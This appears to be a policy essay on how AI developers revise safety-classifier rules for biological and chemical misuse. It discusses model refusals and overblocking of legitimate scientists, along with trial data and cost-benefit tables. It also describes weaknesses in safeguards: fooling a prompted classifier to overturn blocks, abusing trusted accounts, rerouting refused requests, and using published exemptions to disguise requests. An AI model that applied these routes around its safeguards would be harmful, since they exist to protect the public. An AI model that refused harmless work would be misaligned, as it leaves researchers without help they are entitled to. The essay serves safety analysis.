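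Looser rules for some accounts give attackers a new target, since a stolen or dishonestly obtained account may be easier to use than a jailbreak. For example, in the contractor chats reported by The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the flagged conversations later without searching the raw transcripts. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, one of its contractors could probably have hired a malicious person. A trusted tier therefore needs logs and later review even if its users face few blocks.

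### Refusals that no filter can remove

Some refusals come from the guarded model's own training, and changing the classifiers can't remove them. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, the model itself refused 36 (3.6%) and the classifiers blocked another 34 (3.4%). Revising the classifiers could therefore have helped with at most 34 of these 70 conversations.

Those figures are from an old model. In its 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing or bias. That result doesn't cover specialist chemistry, where the share of harmless requests refused could be different.

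Before planning a revision, a developer can send a sample of blocked requests to the guarded model with the filter off. If the model refuses many of them too, users still won't get answers to those requests after the filter is changed. The developer may be able to change the model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic used such edits on Claude.ai to deal with most of the problems it found in how the new models discussed suicide and self-harm. Customers who build on the API write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get these corrections. If the model still refuses with the edited prompt, the model itself needs further training.

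### Choosing among the options

The table compares the options for a developer who already has a trained filter. The times are estimates and leave out the time needed to agree on a rule.

| Option | Speed | Running cost | Precision | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | hours to days, with testing | high if it reads all traffic | can separate similar requests, but may misread a rule | behind trained classifiers in 2025, uncertain now |
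| Policy-reading model | hours to days, with testing | up to 16% of total compute in OpenAI's use | similar, with training in following policies | uncertain, needs its own attack tests |
| Self-assessment | already running on recent Claude models | under 2% | 1% false positives, too many for blocking | doesn't block, and can miss deliberate evasion |
| New threshold | minutes | none | poor, shifts every topic | better if lowered, worse if raised |
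| Fallback instead of refusal | days if a suitable model exists | the weaker model's answers | unchanged | attackers get the weaker model's help |
| Verified access | weeks or months to set up | checking and monitoring users | good for known professionals | depends on account security and logging |
| Retrained classifier | weeks | about 1% in Anthropic's cascade | good if the training data is good | best tested, but needs new tests |

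The prompted classifier is the best temporary choice for a change that depends on the meaning of a request. It is the only quick option that can allow one user's question about a lead test result and block a similar user's question about hiding a poisoning. Its cost is manageable if it runs only on the conversations affected by the change.

When the developer loosens a rule, a prompted classifier needs to recheck only the conversations the old filter blocks. Suppose the old filter blocks 0.05% of a million exchanges and the prompted classifier costs $3 per million tokens. Checking the 500 blocked exchanges, at 20,000 tokens each, costs $30, compared with $60,000 for checking all of them. The extra check delays only people who would otherwise have been blocked. However, an attacker who fools the prompted classifier can now overturn a correct block. The developer should let it overrule the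 old filter only when a request clearly fits the new permission, and should keep a record of every case.

When the developer tightens a rule, the old filter lets the newly forbidden requests through, so the prompted classifier has to find them in ordinary traffic. A cheap topic detector can narrow the search. If it selects 1% of the same million exchanges, reading them costs $600. This is the safer use of a prompted classifier because it can only add blocks, so its mistakes annoy users but don't remove existing protection.

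The developer can switch to the retrained classifier once it does at least as well on paired test questions as the one it replaces and has been through new attack tests. A model with the new rule in its prompt can also relabel the old training examples, so the work on the prompt helps with retraining too.

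## What should prompt a revision, and who checks it?

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology rules in August 2026 because they blocked much more than its estimate of the danger justified. It had not lowered that estimate, and it repeated in the same announcement that the model could give an attacker significant help. A developer may also need new rules because its estimate of the danger has changed, for example after tests show that a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

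A new harm assessment justifies changing a rule only if it concerns the content that the rule covers and differs enough from the old one to change whether the filter should block that content. If a new model is much better at designing molecules, the developer may need to tighten the rule on molecular design, but has no reason to change the rule on reading blood tests. If the filter already blocks some content as dangerous, learning that the content is more dangerous than expected doesn't call for a new rule.

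### Capability tests

Developers usually learn about a new danger from their own capability tests, because they can run these before release. Anthropic says it strengthened the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as a precaution because the model's test results were improving. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), tests clearly showed that the models of 2025 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so Anthropic aimed its safeguards at that time mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. The evidence is no longer certain for current models, so Anthropic extended the rules for its recent models, especially Fable 5, to a wide range of dual-use research.

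In both cases Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out the danger. That is reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic, but it makes rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A model's better score can justify a new prohibition, but lifting one would require showing that the model is harmless, which hardly any score can do.

Capability tests can also miss dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that neither shows when tested alone. Connecting a model to a new tool could therefore make its harm assessment outdated, even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic concedes that a test also can't show that anyone would use a capability to develop a weapon.

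### A trial with novices

Most tests of biological knowledge take place on a computer, but making a weapon requires laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with that work. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

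The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the kind of help that classifiers are supposed to prevent.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
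| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. Because so few people finished, the researchers later used a statistical model to pool the results from all the tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although some benefit is more likely than none. Participants with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

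The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. The actual rates were lower, and at those rates a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. The trial is better evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't translate directly into success in the lab. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, people who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

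None of this can determine what the rules should be for a model released in 2026. Participants used models available in summer 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 outperformed experts on some tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may get more out of newer models with better tools. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists.

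Repeating the trial for every model would be difficult because the results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy must keep adapting to new evidence, which is an argument for rules that a developer can revise.

### What Anthropic found its users doing

The biology chapter of Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it, for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

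| Work | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for making chikungunya virus more transmissible, to be carried out at a military institute | Blocked the requests, though Claude later helped edit related material |
| Planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on two weak models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Didn't block it, and Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
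| An atlas of venom toxins and software for optimising them | Largely didn't interfere |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national research programme | Largely didn't interfere |

In the last three cases, the classifiers seem to have done what their rules required. Anthropic says this was "by design" in the two toxin cases, because the classifier was meant to keep novices from obtaining known catastrophic weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds. More training on the same rules would not have prevented these cases. They are a reason to reconsider the rules, whereas a jailbreak usually needs only a repair.

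Such research may also lead to painkillers, so Anthropic did not conclude that it should forbid all of it. It argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, also called for restricting these capabilities to trusted researchers. The newspaper's headline is stronger than Anthropic's own claims.

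Outsiders can't check the cases, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that scientists in such programmes want American models enough to get around the restrictions, but Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

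Anthropic had found four of the five cases by May, before it loosened Fable 5's rules. The loosening is consistent with those findings, because the August exemptions were for health and education and left professional research blocked. The orthopoxvirus case is more of a problem, because it involved Opus 5, which also answers the requests that Fable 5's biology filter blocks. One grant application, for a project that aimed to weaken a virus, doesn't prove that the fallback is unsafe, but it is a good reason to assess Opus 5 again.

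Evidence from novices and evidence from scientists are relevant to different rules. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the most immediate risk is that help with tasks such as searching the literature and troubleshooting lowers barriers to misuse. A rule against that kind of help might do little about an expert who already knows the literature and wants to finish a project faster.

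### Complaints and silence

People complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, as they did after Fable 5's launch, but someone who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it. For example, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges.

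When Anthropic later searched these exchanges for harmful biology, all but 62 of the transcripts it flagged came from its own teams or from deliberate red teaming. The damage was therefore probably small, but Anthropic could not have known that at the time because logging was also off. The cause was a faulty configuration, but a rule that permits too much could go unnoticed in the same way.

If a team mostly hears about false positives, frequent revisions may gradually make the filter too permissive. Suppose the team adds an exemption every two weeks and accepts each new version if it catches at least 99% as many forbidden requests as the previous one. After 20 revisions, the filter could be catching only about 82% (0.99²⁰) as many as the original did, even though every version passed.

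Testing each version against a fixed reference prevents this. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, sets one such reference by requiring safeguards to be at least as robust as the first constitutional classifiers. This is a fairly weak limit on drift, because Fable 5's biology rules cover much more than the 2025 rules did. Anthropic could drop many of the newer prohibitions and still meet the requirement. A developer should therefore also keep a reference for each category.

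The developer can also search for false negatives. In May 2025, Anthropic was already using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. Its investigators later found people using Claude to develop software for rockets and drone swarms, and the company recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. So evidence of missed harm leads to tighter filters, but the developer has to look for it, while complaints arrive unprompted. As a simple safeguard, the team could review some permitted requests close to the boundary whenever it reviews a batch of complaints.

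### Caution that stays too long

Complaints understate the harm from overblocking. A biologist who switches to another model stops complaining, and nobody can report a treatment that was never developed. If revising the rules were slow and expensive, a precaution based on an old harm assessment could keep blocking legitimate users for years.

An anonymous biologist argued more generally against such precautions in the guest post that Cremieux published in June. The biologist argued that nearly all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new technology must first show that it is unusually dangerous. The biologist also claimed that slow experiments hold biology back more than any shortage of intelligence, and that Anthropic overestimates what a clever model can achieve.

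Hong and colleagues' results give the second point some support, at least for beginners using older models. However, if experiments are the main obstacle, blocking the model also hinders science less, which weakens the post's warning that restrictions could delay new therapies. The demand for proof is hard to meet for any danger that has not yet caused a disaster. But it is fair to ask a developer what evidence would lead it to lift a restriction.

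A restriction can also lose its value without any new finding about the model. If competing models catch up, an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, while the filter still blocks legitimate users. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August assessment of its own risks, praised the company for considering both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what others already offer. The case for a filter rule depends mainly on the added risk.

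### Putting the two costs side by side

A simple calculation makes the choice explicit. For one category of content, the expected yearly harm from allowing it is

harm = q × (r − 1) × s × D

Here q is the yearly chance of a catastrophe by this route without the model's help, and r is how many times greater that chance is with the model's help. D is the damage a catastrophe would do, and s is the share of the added risk that a block would remove. The developer should block the category if the expected yearly harm a block would prevent is greater than the yearly cost of blocking.

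Suppose the category is a group of virology questions. Blocking it affects a million legitimate requests a year at a cost of $2 each, or $2 million a year. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and for now s is 1. The table uses the trial's estimate for r and the two ends of its interval, only as an illustration.

| Chance without the model (q) | r = 0.74 | r = 1.42 | r = 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
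| 1 in 100,000 a year | −$2.6 million | $4.2 million | $16.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | −$0.26 million | $0.42 million | $1.62 million |

A negative figure means the model would hinder the attacker. In the first row, the trial's central estimate supports blocking the questions, but the low end of the interval supports allowing them. In the second row, even the high end supports allowing them. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether q is one in 100,000 or one in a million, which nobody can measure because telling the two apart from experience would take many thousands of years of records.

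The value of s is also uncertain. In the chikungunya case, when Claude refused requests, the people running the platform began sending them to other companies' models. If a block removes only half of the added risk, the harm falls from $4.2 million to $2.1 million, almost exactly the cost of blocking.

The calculation is most useful for easy cases. Explaining a blood count gives an attacker practically no help, so r is close to 1 and the developer should allow it whatever q is. For the virology questions, different guesses can justify either allowing or blocking them. The developer then has a reason to start by blocking them, because it can lift a block later but can't take back an answer. That reason gets weaker the longer the block lasts, since lost research can't be recovered either.

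### Checks on a revision

A decision that depends so much on guesses shouldn't be left only to the people who receive the complaints or sell the product. Anthropic asked internal and outside experts to comment on the new biology rules, which is weaker than requiring their approval. If the company also recorded serious objections and its reasons for overruling them, a reviewer could later check whether the experts had been right.

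An independent reviewer with access to private material can go further. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report. The review didn't cover biology, but a similar one could examine the argument for a new filter rule.

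Such reviews are still largely voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its board, can request an external review of the August risk report. It has not done so, according to Zvi, who thinks it should next time. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require developers to bring in external evaluators and to keep disclosing test results, risks and incidents. The company also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how to fund evaluators working inside AI companies, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

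It matters when evaluators test a classifier. Evaluators who examined Fable 5's biology filter only at launch would have tested a version that Anthropic replaced two months later. No outside audit of a revised classifier constitution appears to be public.

It makes sense to require an independent test before a loosening takes effect, but to let an urgent tightening go live before it is tested. Testing may delay a revision less than it used to. Anthropic reported in October that it had compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties on three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. For each generation, the system did at least as well as the best human submission on each of eight questions, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. This is the company's own result, and it doesn't show how robust the classifiers were. An outside evaluator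 would need access to that system or one as good to test as quickly.

The developer should also keep a dated record of each version of the rules, with the reason for every change. The public log for Anthropic's roadmap could serve as a model, since it includes explanations for missed and altered targets and even the correction of a wrong date. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) suggests what the reasons could look like. It describes detailed constitutions, one of more than 300 lines on harassment alone, in which every rule is meant to settle a borderline case. If the developer records that case, a later editor who wants to delete the rule can see what would become unclear.

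Precautionary rules could also have expiry dates. For content that the developer already considers very likely benign, the block could end automatically unless someone renews it with a reason. For content that might contribute to a catastrophe, automatic expiry is too risky, because a busy team could miss the date. There the date should be a deadline for deciding whether to keep the block, which should stay in place until someone decides to lift it. Anthropic has made a similar commitment about data retention. In April it promised either to set a new goal within six weeks of an internal report or to announce that it wouldn't, and in May it announced that it wouldn't.

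### Publishing the rules

Sharma and colleagues see one advantage of written rules as letting readers learn a classifier's intended behaviour from its constitution. They published their chemical-weapons lists but left out some details of the method for security reasons. Anthropic has not published the constitution of Fable 5's biology classifier, but it has promised to update the public version of *Claude's Constitution* within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

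Publishing the constitution would help users tell a deliberate prohibition from a classifier's mistake, and specialists could point out badly drawn categories. It would also help attackers, because a detailed list of harmful content may show them which steps experts consider most dangerous, and a detailed list of exemptions gives them an idea of how to disguise a request. The arguments for and against publication both get stronger as the constitution becomes more precise. For biological weapons, it seems reasonable to keep the most detailed entries private.

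The developer can still publish the main categories and a short note on each change. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* describes producing customer documentation and test sets from the same constitution that guides the labelling. If done carefully, this would keep a public summary consistent with the real rules.

Auditors could read the full constitution in confidence and use it to audit the training data, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does with its own constitution. If the developer also published a hash of every version, auditors could confirm that they had received the version announced on a given date. They would still have to test the classifier, because a constitution shows only what the developer wants the classifier to block.
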